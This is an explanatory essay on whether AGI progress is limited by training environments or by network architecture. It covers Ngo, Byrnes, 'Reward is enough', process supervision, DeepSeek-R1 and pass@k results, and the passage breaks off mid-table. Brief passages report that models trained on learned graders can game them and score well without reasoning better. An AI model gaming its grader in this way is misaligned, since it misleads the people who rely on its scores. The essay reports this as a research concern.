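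This is good evidence against the idea that one difficult game is enough. It is weaker evidence about environments in general, because all three games are closed worlds with fixed rules, and they resemble each other much more than any of them resembles a workplace or a school. The three failures also give some reason to doubt researchers' judgement about which tasks require general intelligence. Ngo suggests that anyone who thinks they have found such tasks should ask how they differ from the earlier researchers who thought the same.

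He also gives a reason to expect specialists. Each training loss measures performance on a specific task, so it doesn't reward a network for solving that task in a way that would also work on tasks it has never seen. Researchers can add more tasks, but never anything close to the full range that an AGI should handle. Large networks are very good at learning exactly what the feedback rewards, and can even memorise random answers.

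The standard tool against memorising is *regularisation*, which usually means adding a penalty for complexity to the loss. Ngo expected it to help a lot, but didn't know whether it could turn a hard-path environment into an easy-path one. The table shows why that is hard to know. A penalty of more than 2 points per trick would make reasoning the better first step. But a real penalty applies to something like the size of the weights, and reasoning needs weights too. If the penalty is 1 point for every step in either direction, the network still begins with tricks and stops after two of them. So regularisation helps if the general solution is also the simpler one, and Ngo was unsure whether it is when tasks are very different. Preventing a network from memorising its training photos is a modest achievement compared with learning mathematics, which people can do even though their ancestors didn't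 evolve for it.

### What our own existence shows

The obvious reply is that it has already happened once. Evolution produced people without anyone designing the environment, so how hard can it be?

Ngo answers that we would be here to ask this question however rare environments that reward general intelligence are. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) had earlier analysed this problem in detail. Under its *Non-hard Intelligence* hypothesis, a smooth path leads from primitive nervous systems to human-level brains, and most planets with life evolve human-level intelligence. Under *Hard Intelligence*, only one such planet in 10^1000 does. Under either hypothesis, every civilisation that examines its own past will find that evolution produced intelligence, because planets where it didn't have no one to look. This is called an *observation selection effect*.

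Philosophers dispute whether it cancels the evidence completely. Suppose there are 1,000 planets with life, and we are undecided between a theory on which 100 of them produce intelligent observers and a theory on which only one does. Under the *Self-Sampling Assumption*, we should reason as if we were a random member of all observers. On both theories every observer lives on a planet where intelligence evolved, so finding ourselves on one isn't evidence for either theory. The *Self-Indication Assumption* adds that our existence favours theories with more observers, which multiplies the odds of the first theory over the second by 100. Ngo's argument depends on something like the first assumption and fails under the second. Shulman and Bostrom don't choose between the two, but they note that the second assumption leads to enormous confidence that intelligence evolves easily, almost without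 looking at any evidence, which some people will find objectionable.

#### Ten ingredients and five locks

Ngo says our history would still support easy paths to general intelligence if we searched it carefully and found nothing special, but he doesn't think that is our situation. He gives an incomplete list of ten things that may have pushed our ancestors towards general intelligence: large groups, the calories in cooked meat, coordinated hunting, sexual selection, long childhoods, teaching, catching people who break norms, dexterous fingers, vocal ability and sharp senses. If general intelligence required all ten, and each occurred independently in half of environments, about one environment in a thousand would have them all. The one-half figure is invented, and nobody knows how many of the ten were necessary.

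Shulman and Bostrom drew some evidence from Earth's history despite the selection effect. In an example they borrow from the economist Robin Hanson, someone has an hour to pick five locks by trial and error, and we hear only about the successes. Among those successes, the hard locks all seem to have taken about the same time, even if one of them would normally take a million years. The time left over is also about as long as the typical gap between hard locks. Earth probably had about a billion habitable years left when we appeared, out of roughly five and a half billion. That suggests only a handful of *hard steps*, meaning steps that would normally take longer than the planet's habitable lifetime. With seven such steps, only 21% of the planets that produce intelligence would have done it as early as ours did.

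The same model implies that at most one hard step happened in the six million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. Several of Ngo's ten ingredients, such as cooking, probably belong to that period. They could all have been fairly unlikely, but probably no more than one was extremely unlikely. However, intelligence arrived late in Earth's habitable period, and the physicist Brandon Carter argued from this that most planets like ours never produce it.

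#### Elephants, and animals with bigger brains

Other animals provide evidence too, because the selection effect guarantees only that *our* line became intelligent. Our last common ancestor with octopuses was a tiny worm-like creature that lived at least 560 million years ago, yet octopuses have memory and use tools. Crows and elephants also became clever on separate branches. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that evolving brains like these from the first nervous systems was probably not extremely hard. But they caution that the abilities of octopuses and crows may not scale up to human intelligence, just as chess programs didn't. All these animals also inherited the same nervous system from the worm, so a single lucky event could explain why they all became intelligent.

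Ngo uses a thought experiment to consider the remaining step from clever animals to humans. In it, a species is given as many neurons as a human has, with no increase in its brain's size, weight or energy use. Its body stays the same while its brain evolves for a hundred million years with no humans around. Nearly every species would gain some skills useful in its own way of life. If easy-path environments are common, many species should also end up doing advanced mathematics or discovering scientific laws. Ngo expects that most wouldn't, because some animals are too solitary to need much communication, some can't handle complex tools, and some would soon exploit other animals so well that further intelligence would bring them little benefit.

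One commenter restated this as an argument about elephants. They are long-lived and social, with huge brains and a trunk that can manipulate objects, and they live in a world fairly similar to that of early humans, but they didn't become as intelligent as us. Ngo clarified that his claim is that elephants *wouldn't* reach human-level intelligence. The fact that they *didn't* is hardly informative, because if they had, they would be the ones asking why primates hadn't. He added that the elephants' environment is not a random sample, since it shares so much with ours.

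The correction is right, but the argument still depends on a guess, because nobody can run the experiment and Ngo says we should mostly ignore what we can observe about elephants. A reader who expects enlarged elephants to develop general intelligence within a hundred million years has no reason to change their mind. Even so, we can't treat human evolution as a demonstration that environments like ours usually produce it.

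### What a designer can do that evolution couldn't

Unlike natural selection, AI researchers can aim for intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom list ways in which evolution was inefficient by an engineer's standards. A better brain uses more energy and takes longer to mature, which can outweigh its benefits. Much of the selection was driven by other pressures, such as the arms race between immune systems and parasites. An engineer could also notice when a population was stuck and give it a series of gradually harder intelligence tests. They think the best environment for producing intelligence is unlikely to be the one that copies nature most closely.

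Byrnes gave an example of such an advantage. Language has a chicken-and-egg problem, because speaking in rich concepts is useful only if someone can understand them, and learning to understand them is useful only if someone is speaking. Similarly, there is little pressure to evolve the abilities that a technological society needs until such a society exists. Byrnes suspects that this is why human-like intelligence took so long to evolve. An AI doesn't face either problem, since people have already written down an enormous amount of language for it to learn from. Ngo agreed and added the point to his post.

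But he doubted that every ingredient would be so easy to supply. If general tool use matters, a simulation has to let an agent pick up, bend, break and combine objects freely, and in 2020 even the best video games did not come close to allowing this. Scientific reasoning might be even harder to supply, because a model may need thousands or millions of example theories before it learns to invent new ones rather than repeat known ones, and science has not produced that many. Worst of all, nobody knows which of the missing ingredients matter, and finding out could take years.

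When Ngo repeated in 2021 that rich artificial environments would be hard to make, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher known for warning that AI could wipe out humanity, disagreed. He compared the task to computer science problems that are much easier to pose than to solve. By this reasoning, making an environment harder for a smarter AI should take less work than making the AI smart enough to cope with it. The argument is persuasive about difficulty, but Ngo was more concerned with whether environments reward general intelligence. Go is much harder for a computer than chess, yet moving from chess to Go produced a better specialist rather than a more general intelligence.

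#### The 10,000-fold compute test

Ngo asks what researchers would train on if they had 10,000 times more compute and algorithms from ten years ahead. A person's answer shows which hypothesis they believe. Someone who believes in easy paths can name almost any rich environment, while someone who believes in hard paths would have to say that we don't know yet.

Could they just rerun evolution? Shulman and Bostrom estimated what that would take. They start from about 10^24 neurons in all the world's insects and multiply by ten to cover the other animals, which gives 10^25. A very simple model of a neuron needs about 1,000 operations per second, and squeezing a billion years into one year multiplies everything by another billion:

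10^25 × 10^3 × 10^9 = 10^37 operations per second

Shulman and Bostrom's full range runs from 10^31 to 10^44, depending largely on how detailed the simulated neurons are, and it leaves out the compute needed to simulate bodies and surroundings. The fastest supercomputer at the time managed 10^16. A machine 10,000 times faster would still have been 100 billion times too slow for the bottom of the range. Shortcuts could save many orders of magnitude, though Shulman and Bostrom say they can't tell whether that means 5, 10 or 25. So even with the extra compute, researchers would still have to work out what to train on.

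A less exotic answer in 2020 was to train on more text. Researchers did that for several years and then added tasks with checkable answers. They therefore passed a mild version of Ngo's test, because they found worthwhile uses for far more compute than GPT-3 had used. People still disagree about whether those uses lead all the way to AGI.

#### What GPT-3 changed

Shah had agreed with Ngo. He wrote that the plausibility of hard paths was one of the main reasons he expected AGI later than others who thought deep learning would produce it. After GPT-3 showed considerable generality, he began to put more weight on the possibility that designing the environment wouldn't be too hard. Ngo agreed, and said GPT-3 had also moved him towards thinking that the environment mattered less than he had believed.

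GPT-3 is better evidence than anything in the evolutionary argument. Nobody designed the text on the internet to produce general intelligence, and predicting the next word looks like a narrow task. If the hard paths hypothesis were true in a strong form, we would expect a network trained that way to learn little beyond word statistics. But GPT-3 could do new tasks after seeing a few examples in its prompt. Ngo still thought it plausible that training on language alone would level off before a model learned to reason. Text is also an unusual environment, because it contains the results of so much human thinking. Its success shows that at least one easily available environment leads much further toward general intelligence than chess did, but not that most do.

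### "Reward is enough"

*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021), a DeepMind paper, makes a much bolder case for the easy-paths side. It proposes that most if not all of the abilities we associate with intelligence can arise from maximising a single reward in a sufficiently rich environment. A squirrel that only wants to avoid hunger has to recognise good nuts, remember where it buried them and bluff rivals who might steal them. Another example is an imagined agent that gets one point for each round pebble it collects. To collect as many as possible, it would have to find beaches, understand tides and use vehicles, and eventually it might found a company to gather pebbles. If maximising even this reward takes so many abilities, the choice of reward can't matter very much.

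They are nearly as unconcerned about the choice of environment. They write that different environments will produce different kinds of intelligence, but that some kind will emerge in any of them, just as children develop sophisticated abilities in any culture. However, human cultures differ from each other far less than StarCraft differs from the real world. Every culture has language and adults who look after children, and every child has a brain that evolved to learn from both.

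Silver and colleagues also interpret the history of Go differently from Ngo. Earlier researchers had treated openings, tactics and endgames as separate problems. AlphaZero learned all of them together, with no reward except +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Ngo notes that this kind of program can't do anything except play. The two observations are compatible, since the program acquired the abilities its environment demanded and no others. If that pattern holds, general intelligence needs an environment that demands nearly every ability, which is why Silver and colleagues' argument relies on surroundings about as complex as the natural world. Accepting that argument is consistent with agreeing with Ngo that we may struggle to build such an environment.

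Ngo's two questions also show a weakness in the argument. *Reward is enough* makes a good case that a generally intelligent agent would collect the most pebbles, but says much less about whether training would produce that agent. An agent that begins with random movements would first learn to walk along a beach picking up pebbles, and every small change from there towards founding a company would mean collecting fewer pebbles in the meantime. Silver and colleagues admit that they can't guarantee how quickly their agents would learn, and that "one may construct artificial environments in which learning will fail". The claim that powerful agents will succeed in practice is a conjecture. Course slides from McGill University call the paper a thought experiment, which seems fair.

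Ngo made a similar distinction in a 2022 interview that Filan published as *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*. In some abstract sense, Ngo said, dog breeding rewards a dog that takes over the world, since such a dog could have as many puppies as it liked. No one worries about this, because breeding doesn't push dogs in that direction in practice. Ngo was talking about AI safety, where it is reassuring that training may never reach the extreme optimum, but the same point weakens the case that pebble collecting will lead to AGI.

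#### The critics

TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) objects that the claim is too vague to mean much, and that its proponents repeat it instead of offering specific evidence. The objection has some force, because if an agent fails to become intelligent, a defender can always say that its environment wasn't rich enough, and nobody can prove them wrong without a measure of richness.

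Alexander's *Can reinforcement learning learn itself* makes a more precise challenge. Designing reinforcement learning agents takes intelligence, and people can do it, so an AGI should be able to as well. If reward is enough, some environment must therefore reward an agent for designing good agents. Alexander sketches one in which the agent writes a program of a certain length and its reward is a measure of how good a learner that program is. A good learner does well across many environments, but the best-known formal measure of this, by Legg and Hutter, is impossible to compute, so the environment can't use it to calculate the reward.

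An agent might learn to design other agents as a step towards a different goal, like the pebble collector with its company. Alexander replies that we could never be sure it would take that step, because a clever learner might find a way around it. Image classifiers meant to recognise malignant tumours learned to look for the rulers in the photographs. This is a real example of Ngo's narrow trick and a better reason for doubt than the problem of measurement, since a rough grader may be good enough to train on. AI companies now train models specifically for coding and AI research, so they are trying a version of Alexander's environment with rough graders.

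Alexander also denies that evolution was reinforcement learning, because it involves no rewards and any score we might invent for it would be flawed. For example, a mutation could make animals more fertile but also more sensitive to heat, so that their descendants multiply for generations until a heat wave kills them all. A score based on the number of offspring would have rated the first mutant a great success. If Alexander is right, human evolution is a poor precedent for training by reward, even apart from the selection effect.

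### Ngo's later views

By September 2021 Ngo had moved some way towards the easy paths hypothesis. He now saw a continuous spectrum between memorising patterns and general intelligence. To memorise more and more patterns from the real world, he argued, a network has to start understanding some of them at a higher level and using one to infer another, so it gradually builds a model of the world. He admitted that he came to this view only after seeing the GPT models. On this view, the tricks and reasoning in the table would no longer compete, because learning enough tricks about a varied enough world would lead a network to reason.

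His account of human evolution changed in the same direction. Human and chimpanzee brains are very similar and the two lines separated recently, so he doubted that they run fundamentally different algorithms. He attributed the gap between the species to humans' bigger brains, small adaptations that make children attend to language and copy others, and a rich culture to grow up in. An AI trained on human writing has that culture from the start. The environment still plays a large role in this account, but its crucial part, human culture, already exists.

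Ngo also expected the pattern of chess and Go to continue, with AIs becoming superhuman at proving theorems, programming and many office jobs before anyone built an AGI. The scores on FrontierMath and the Remote Labor Index fit this reasonably well, since AIs do far better at mathematics than at freelance work. However, one language model can now attempt both, which no chess or Go program could, so its uneven performance differs from the narrowness Ngo described in 2020.

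Ngo still held one part of the original worry. He distinguished training on bounded tasks from open-ended reinforcement learning, in which an agent pursues long-term goals in a rich environment. He thought the open-ended kind was a long way off, partly because rich artificial environments would be hard to create and partly because in the real world it takes a long time to find out whether a long-term plan has worked.

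## Whether early language models lacked the right architecture or the right training

GPT-3 could write a passable news story, but it was unreliable at tasks that took several steps of reasoning. In 2020, Byrnes and Ngo roughly agreed on this but drew opposite conclusions.

GPT-3 is a *Transformer*, a network in which each layer updates its representation of every word using the words before it. In the comments on *Environments as a bottleneck in AGI development*, Byrnes wrote that language had been enough to give GPT-3 a wide array of human-like concepts, and that the model had "the wrong architecture, not the wrong environment". Transformers learn more from a given body of text than the simplest networks do, and he saw no reason why some later architecture shouldn't learn to reason from the same text.

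Ngo replied that the *content* of what a network learns comes from its environment. Nobody had built knowledge of language into GPT-3 by, say, using a separate Transformer for each part of speech. He expected future architectures to be more powerful but also more general, so whether one became an AGI would depend heavily on what it was trained on. He also argued that if a system does well at a task without being able to reason, the task probably doesn't require reasoning. He applied this to both GPT-3 and Deep Blue, the chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, but called the evidence from GPT-3 significantly weaker.

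Byrnes then deliberately caricatured both views, and Ngo and Shah both accepted his version of theirs. In the caricature of Byrnes's view, Transformers can't reason, but someone will invent an architecture and learning algorithm that can, and it will become an AGI when trained on the same text as GPT-3. In the caricature of Ngo and Shah's view, reasoning is a property of the trained model, so a new architecture trained on the same text won't reason either. Shah added that nobody yet knew whether a larger Transformer could reason. He also thought a better architecture might reach AGI on text alone, but probably only in the degenerate sense that its designers had built the intelligence into it themselves.

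Byrnes's view suggests an experiment that trains a different architecture on the same text, while Ngo's suggests training a Transformer on a different task. AI companies have since done the latter on an enormous scale.

### The bitter lesson

Both men accepted the "bitter lesson" of Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. Sutton argued in 2019 that researchers keep building their own understanding of chess, Go or speech into their programs, and that "general methods that leverage computation" keep outperforming those programs.

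Ngo took this as a warning that people won't manage to build a bias towards reasoning into a network. He found it quite plausible that later architectures would reason better because they were more powerful in general, but not that anyone would design one specifically for reasoning.

Byrnes took the lesson to be that the best solution to a problem will be a general method, not that every general method will solve the problem with enough compute. A plain network that connects every unit to every unit in the next layer is among the most general methods, but no amount of compute will make it do what a Transformer does.

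Byrnes's logic is right. Sutton's essay also names search as one of the two methods that keep improving with compute (the other is learning), and Byrnes wanted to build in a kind of search. So the disagreement is over whether a bias towards reasoning resembles search or a library of chess openings, which Sutton would expect to lose, and neither of them settled that question.

### Byrnes's case against the Transformer

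Byrnes explained his argument in more detail soon afterwards. He had very low confidence in it, and in 2023 he added a warning that readers shouldn't assume he still believed it. His explanation remains the clearest statement of what the architecture might lack.

He thinks the brain understands things through *analysis by synthesis*, searching for a model of the world that would have produced what the senses report. To read a handwritten digit this way, a program keeps one model of how people draw a 0, another of how they draw a 1, and so on, and picks whichever best accounts for the image. The models also combine, so someone who knows "purple" and "jar" can picture a purple jar. The search can continue for as long as it needs to, as when a person stares at a line of code for a minute before seeing the error.

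Byrnes guessed that a Transformer learns to imitate a fixed stretch of this search. That leaves it with two main handicaps:

- **Depth.** GPT-3 has 96 layers, so it gets 96 rounds of processing before each word, however hard the problem is.
- **New concepts.** A physics student can read one good explanation of an unfamiliar idea and then build on it. GPT-3's weights don't change as it reads, and Byrnes thought its temporary activity could take it only a couple of steps beyond the concepts in its training text.

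He suspected a third, that the imitation would break down in unusual cases, but was less sure of it. He also mentioned in passing that GPT-3 had no reward signal. He thought its absence might matter a great deal, but attributed it to OpenAI not having got around to adding one rather than to the architecture.

Byrnes argued that some computations don't suit neural networks. His example was AlphaZero's tree search, which engineers had programmed by hand and which he thought an ordinary network might need a million times more computation to imitate. Gwern answered that researchers had already built networks that construct and search their own trees, and that a well-trained network absorbs much of what a search would find. Byrnes gave up the general claim but kept a narrower one, that any *particular* architecture is hopelessly inefficient at some things. He may have conceded more than he had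 to, since AlphaGo Zero lost over 2,000 Elo points without its search.

Another commenter pointed out that GPT-3 sometimes answered a hard question correctly if prompted to talk the problem through. Doing so can add depth, because a language model writes one *token* (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and everything it has written becomes input for the next. A 1,000-token answer therefore allows up to 96,000 rounds of processing in sequence instead of 96. Byrnes replied that the model has to reinterpret its own notes for every token, and might spend 30 layers just getting back to where it was. Each token also carries little information, at most about 17 bits if the model chooses from a vocabulary of 100,000.

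### Marking good reasoning

Annotating GPT-3's training text for good reasoning, as Ngo proposed, would have taken a huge amount of work, and nobody did it. OpenAI tried something similar on mathematics. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) had a version of GPT-4 write solutions to competition problems with one step on each line. They then paid people to mark each step as right, wrong or ambiguous, up to the first mistake, and collected 800,000 marks on 75,000 solutions. Checking each step is called *process supervision*, as opposed to *outcome supervision*, which checks only the final answer.

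A grader was trained on the marks to estimate the chance that each step is correct, and a solution's score is the product of those chances. A solution with five steps at 95% each scores 0.77. If one of the five falls to 30%, the score drops to 0.24, so one step that is probably wrong is enough to give the whole solution a low score.

Lightman and colleagues tested the grader by generating up to 1,860 solutions to each of 500 problems and checking the one it ranked highest, which was correct 78.2% of the time. On recent exam questions in calculus, physics, chemistry and competition mathematics, with 100 solutions to choose from, the step grader chose a correct one 72.9% of the time, against 63.8% for a grader trained on final answers and 61.3% for taking the most common answer. The step grader and the final-answer grader had learned from different sets of solutions, so the team repeated the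 comparison with small models trained on identical solutions, using the large step grader in place of human markers. The models trained on step-by-step marks still did better at every quantity of data.

So better feedback did help an existing architecture, as Ngo had predicted, but only in a limited way. Lightman and colleagues deliberately left reinforcement learning for later, so the model that wrote the solutions never learned from the marks. The marks only helped to find good reasoning among the 1,860 solutions already written, and at least one of those had to be correct for this to work.

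Training a model directly on such a grader's scores has proved risky. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that the model can learn to exploit the grader's weaknesses and score well without reasoning any better. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) raises the same concern and proposes replacing learned step graders with checks a program can run. It also notes a problem specific to agents, where it is often unclear until much later whether an action was correct.

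### DeepSeek-R1

In August 2024 Karpathy wrote, in a passage quoted on Simon Willison's blog, that nobody had yet convincingly achieved large-scale reinforcement learning on a language model in an open domain with a real objective. The usual reward came from a model of what human raters seem to like, which he called "just a vibe check". He blamed the difficulty of getting actual rewards outside games, which amounts to a shortage of environments, much as Ngo had feared.

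Five months later the Chinese company DeepSeek showed how far a model could get on questions with checkable answers. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes training a model called R1-Zero, which began as the company's pretrained model V3-Base and then learned by reinforcement learning alone. Each round of training worked like this:

1. The model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions, in subjects such as mathematics and programming.
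2. A program compared the final answer with the correct one, or ran the code against tests. The model also earned credit for putting its reasoning and its answer inside the right markers. Nothing graded the reasoning itself. DeepSeek avoided learned graders for these questions because it had seen models game them.
3. Each answer received an *advantage*, A = (r − mean) / (standard deviation), where r is its reward and the mean and standard deviation are those of its group of 16.
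4. The learning algorithm made answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely.

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, ignoring the formatting credit. If 4 of the 16 answers are correct, each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only one is correct, its advantage is 3.87, so the algorithm reinforces a correct answer more strongly when correct answers are rarer.

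DeepSeek ran 10,400 rounds of training, or about 5.3 million answers. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for strong American high school students, the model's accuracy on a single attempt rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. A majority vote among several of its answers reached 86.7%. DeepSeek's figure of 1.6 passes through the data implies about 208,000 training questions. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) notes that the questions came from unknown sources, so outsiders can't tell how closely they resembled the test.

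The model's answers grew to hundreds and then thousands of tokens without any instruction to think for longer, and it began to recheck its work and try other approaches. After 8,200 rounds of training, DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of an answer to 65,536 tokens, and accuracy jumped. These results count against Byrnes's argument about depth, because they suggest that a Transformer can learn through rewards to make good use of its own notes.

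#### How much the architecture had changed

The network had the same structure at 77.9% as at 15.6%. Comparing V3 with GPT-3 is harder. V3 is still a Transformer, but it has 671 billion weights against GPT-3's 175 billion and splits most of them into specialised blocks called experts, so that each token uses only about 37 billion. It also compresses what it keeps from earlier text, so long answers need much less memory. Its pretraining text was also roughly fifty times larger than GPT-3's, so nobody can say how much of the difference between the two models comes from architecture. However, V3 has only 61 layers, so it does fewer rounds of processing per token than GPT-3 did, yet it became far better at reasoning.

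Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* lists the landmark discoveries that led to modern language models. After the Transformer in 2017, it lists chatbots trained on human feedback in 2022 and chain of thought (reasoning in writing before answering) in 2024. The later two concern how people train and use the network, and neither requires a new architecture. However, the leading companies don't publish their architectures, so their latest models may differ more from the original Transformer than open models do.

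#### Reasoning as training text

R1-Zero's output was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. DeepSeek made the finished product, R1, by alternating reinforcement learning with ordinary training on examples. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes one stage in which the model generated many candidate answers and DeepSeek combined the best with other material, producing about 800,000 samples.

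DeepSeek also used R1's reasoning to train smaller models, a technique called *distillation*. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) reports that this worked better than applying the same reinforcement learning directly to a small model. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the most surprising part of the release was that about 800,000 samples of good reasoning could turn other models into reasoners. Epoch AI reports that developers of training environments describe the same practice of using successful attempts at a task as training text.

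This is nearly what Ngo proposed in 2020, except that a model wrote the reasoning and a program did much of the grading. The small models kept the same architecture and got better at reasoning because they trained on better text. This is the best evidence in this episode for Ngo's position.

But needing such special text could be a sign of a poor learner. *I think I agree with this?*, a forum post about how much algorithmic progress is really progress in data, compares language models to the expert systems of the 1980s, whose builders paid specialists to spell out their knowledge as rules. Companies now pay specialists for worked examples, which the post takes as a sign that the models lack the "critical core of learning" an AGI would need. People learn to reason from far less. The success of Ngo's remedy therefore doesn't rule out Byrnes's diagnosis, because better data might be making up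 for a weak learning method.

### Byrnes after the reasoning models

None of this changed Byrnes's mind. In 2025, in *Foom & Doom 1*, he called language models the wrong class of algorithm and predicted that they would never scale to superintelligence, with or without RLVR. He said he wouldn't argue for that belief there and could be wrong. He also requires far more of AGI than doing well on a mathematics exam. His example is an AI that founds a company and grows it to a billion dollars a year in revenue with no human help.

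He does argue that something much better exists, citing the human cortex as proof. He describes it as a largely uniform learning algorithm that starts out untrained, and points out that people with one basic brain design invented farming, science and computers. He guesses that an AI built on similar principles could reach human level after training on something like a single gaming graphics card. The cortex is good evidence that a more efficient learner is possible, but much weaker evidence that Transformers can't reach the same level less efficiently.

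Others share his doubts about the current approach. *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, an article on the news site Transformer, quotes Yann LeCun, formerly of Meta, as saying that scaling up language models won't be enough for human-level AI. It also quotes OpenAI's co-founder Ilya Sutskever, who thinks the field has returned to an "age of research".

In March 2026 Byrnes returned to depth and new concepts in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*. He imagines removing linear algebra, and everything that depends on it, from a model's training text, then giving the trained model linear algebra textbooks to read. He predicts that the model couldn't extend the subject. Understanding eigenvectors requires understanding matrix multiplication, which requires understanding matrices, and the model has to work all of this out in one pass through its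 layers before it writes the next token. He says its own notes won't help, because on the next pass they will be as unintelligible to it as the textbooks.

A critic in the comments answered that a model's notes carry the results of its last layers back to its first ones. With enough reinforcement learning, the critic argued, a model might learn to write explanations suited to its early layers, and to look for a different explanation when one fails. Byrnes replied that such notes would just be a longer textbook.

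DeepSeek's results favour the critic's view on problems that require long chains of familiar ideas. They provide little evidence about Byrnes's scenario, since competition problems don't require anyone to learn a new branch of mathematics. Nobody has run the linear algebra experiment, which would distinguish between the two views far better than another exam score.

*General Intelligence Requires Reward-based Pretraining* (2025) reports a milder version of this. Models that could easily print or sort things in Python struggled to do the same in obscure programming languages with unfamiliar syntax, as did o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. Byrnes could count this in his favour, although the paper's proposed remedy is a different kind of pretraining, based on reward. The models it tested are also old by now.

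Later models can solve problems well beyond the level of school competitions, as their scores on FrontierMath show. But the FrontierMath problems don't require a model to learn a branch of mathematics missing from its training text either.

### Yao's third answer

Like Karpathy, Shunyu Yao thinks agents had lacked the prior from language pretraining, which didn't come from reinforcement learning. Yao, then a researcher at OpenAI, thought it was a mistake to look to the architecture or the environment instead. His April 2025 essay *The Second Half* divides reinforcement learning into the algorithm, the environment and the prior. Academics had concentrated on the algorithm. OpenAI put a lot of effort into environments, including Universe, and still couldn't get agents to use computers.

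He adds that the prior made it useful to let agents reason before acting. A thought doesn't change the outside world or earn any reward by itself, and there are infinitely many possible thoughts, so letting an agent think when it knows nothing only makes its search harder. A pretrained model already has some idea of which thoughts are likely to help.

R1-Zero fits this well. V3-Base solved 15.6% of the AIME problems before any reinforcement learning, which would mean two or three correct answers in an average group of 16 attempts. With random weights it would have written gibberish, every answer would have scored the same, and the learning algorithm would have had nothing to learn from. But Xiong, Pu and colleagues (2026) point out in *PriorZero* that a fixed language prior doesn't adapt by itself to how a particular environment behaves over a long task.

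Yao's answer partly supports both the environment side and the architecture side. Ngo and Byrnes both called text an environment, and in that sense an environment produced the prior. But Ngo worried that people would have to *design* the right environment, and nobody designed the internet for this. The network also had to be able to learn from the text. Byrnes notes that a well-known 2020 comparison found different returns to compute for Transformers and LSTMs, an older kind of network.

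Yao uses "environment" more narrowly, for a world that an agent acts in, so the prior counts for neither side. That definition is more useful for deciding what to work on. R1-Zero had both a prior and tasks, and it did what neither Universe, which had plenty of tasks but no prior, nor GPT-3, which had only a prior, could do. In the earlier table's terms, priors and environments look like complements.

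### Whether reinforcement learning adds anything new

If the prior matters so much, reinforcement learning might only be bringing out what pretraining had already put there. Researchers test this with *pass@k*, the share of problems on which at least one of k attempts succeeds. For a problem with pass rate p, the chance is

1 − (1 − p)^k

In a hypothetical test of 100 problems, the base model has a 5% pass rate on every problem. After reinforcement learning, it has an 80% pass rate on 70 of them and never solves the other 30.

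| Attempts (k) | Base model | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 56% |
| 8 | 34% | 70% |
| 24 | 71% | 70% |
| 256 | nearly 100% | 70% |

By the measure in the first row, training made the model eleven times better. But the last row shows that the model also lost the ability to solve 30 problems, because it now tries the same few approaches every time.

Yue and colleagues found this kind of crossing in real models. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) compares models before and after RLVR on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, across several model families and learning algorithms. The trained models scored higher than the base models at k = 1 but lower when k was large. The base models also already produced the trained models' lines of reasoning some of the time. Distillation, by contrast, gave a model new patterns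 of reasoning from its teacher.

The measure rewards lucky guesses. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses will include the right answer 64% of the time. But lucky guesses can't be the whole explanation, since the same thing happened in programming, where a random guess has almost no chance of passing the tests.

The stronger reply is that Yue and colleagues may have tested models that hadn't trained for long enough, or on varied enough tasks. ProRL, a 2025 Nvidia project, trained a small model for much longer on a wider mix of problems, including logic puzzles. The trained model solved some problems that its base model failed on every attempt. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also argues that reinforcement learning can extend reasoning beyond the base model's capacity, given a suitable *curriculum*, or sequence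 of tasks.

The learning algorithm helps to explain why both camps could be right. Suppose the base model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts. If training samples attempts in groups of 16, only about one group in 600 will contain a success, so the model will learn almost nothing from training on that problem alone. If it first practises on easier problems that use the same methods, its pass rate on the hard one may rise enough for it to learn from that problem too. Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities would then depend a good deal on the choice of training tasks, which is a question about environments.

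On long tasks, it is hard to distinguish bringing out an ability from adding one. If a base model gets each step of a 200-step proof right 90% of the time, it completes the proof about once in 1.4 billion attempts. If the reliability of each step rises to 99.5%, it succeeds 37% of the time. The base model could already do every step, but someone who had only that model would be very unlikely to see the whole proof.

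## Experiments that vary environments and architectures separately

DeepSeek's results can't separate the effects of prior, tasks and architecture, because all three differed from GPT-3's. A controlled experiment could separate the effects of environments and architecture by training one agent on each combination of two environment sets and two networks, with the same learning algorithm and compute. All four agents would then attempt tasks that neither training set contained.

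The table gives invented scores for four possible outcomes. The last column is the *interaction*, the amount by which the gain from making both changes exceeds the sum of the separate gains.

| If this were true | Neither changed | Better environments only | Better network only | Both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environments are the constraint | 40 | 60 | 41 | 61 | 0 |
| Architecture is the constraint | 40 | 41 | 60 | 61 | 0 |
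| The two are substitutes | 40 | 60 | 60 | 62 | −18 |
| The two are complements | 40 | 42 | 42 | 65 | +21 |

The bottom row is the treacherous one, because either change alone gains only 2 points.

If a test is so easy that one improvement brings the score close to 100, a second can add little, and the two will look like substitutes even if they aren't.

### Two networks and nine sets of levels

Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues at OpenAI ran something close to this test in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). They used CoinRun, a simple platform game in which a character starts on the far left and has to reach a coin on the far right without touching an obstacle. A program generates the levels, so the supply is practically endless. The researchers trained agents with two different networks on nine sets of levels, ranging from 100 levels to an unlimited supply. The older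 network had three convolutional layers and came from the later version of DeepMind's Atari agent. The newer one, IMPALA-CNN, was deeper and used residual blocks. Every agent trained for 256 million steps, however many levels it had, and then played levels it had never seen.

| Training levels | Older network, unseen levels solved | Deeper network, unseen levels solved | Older network's failures ÷ deeper network's |
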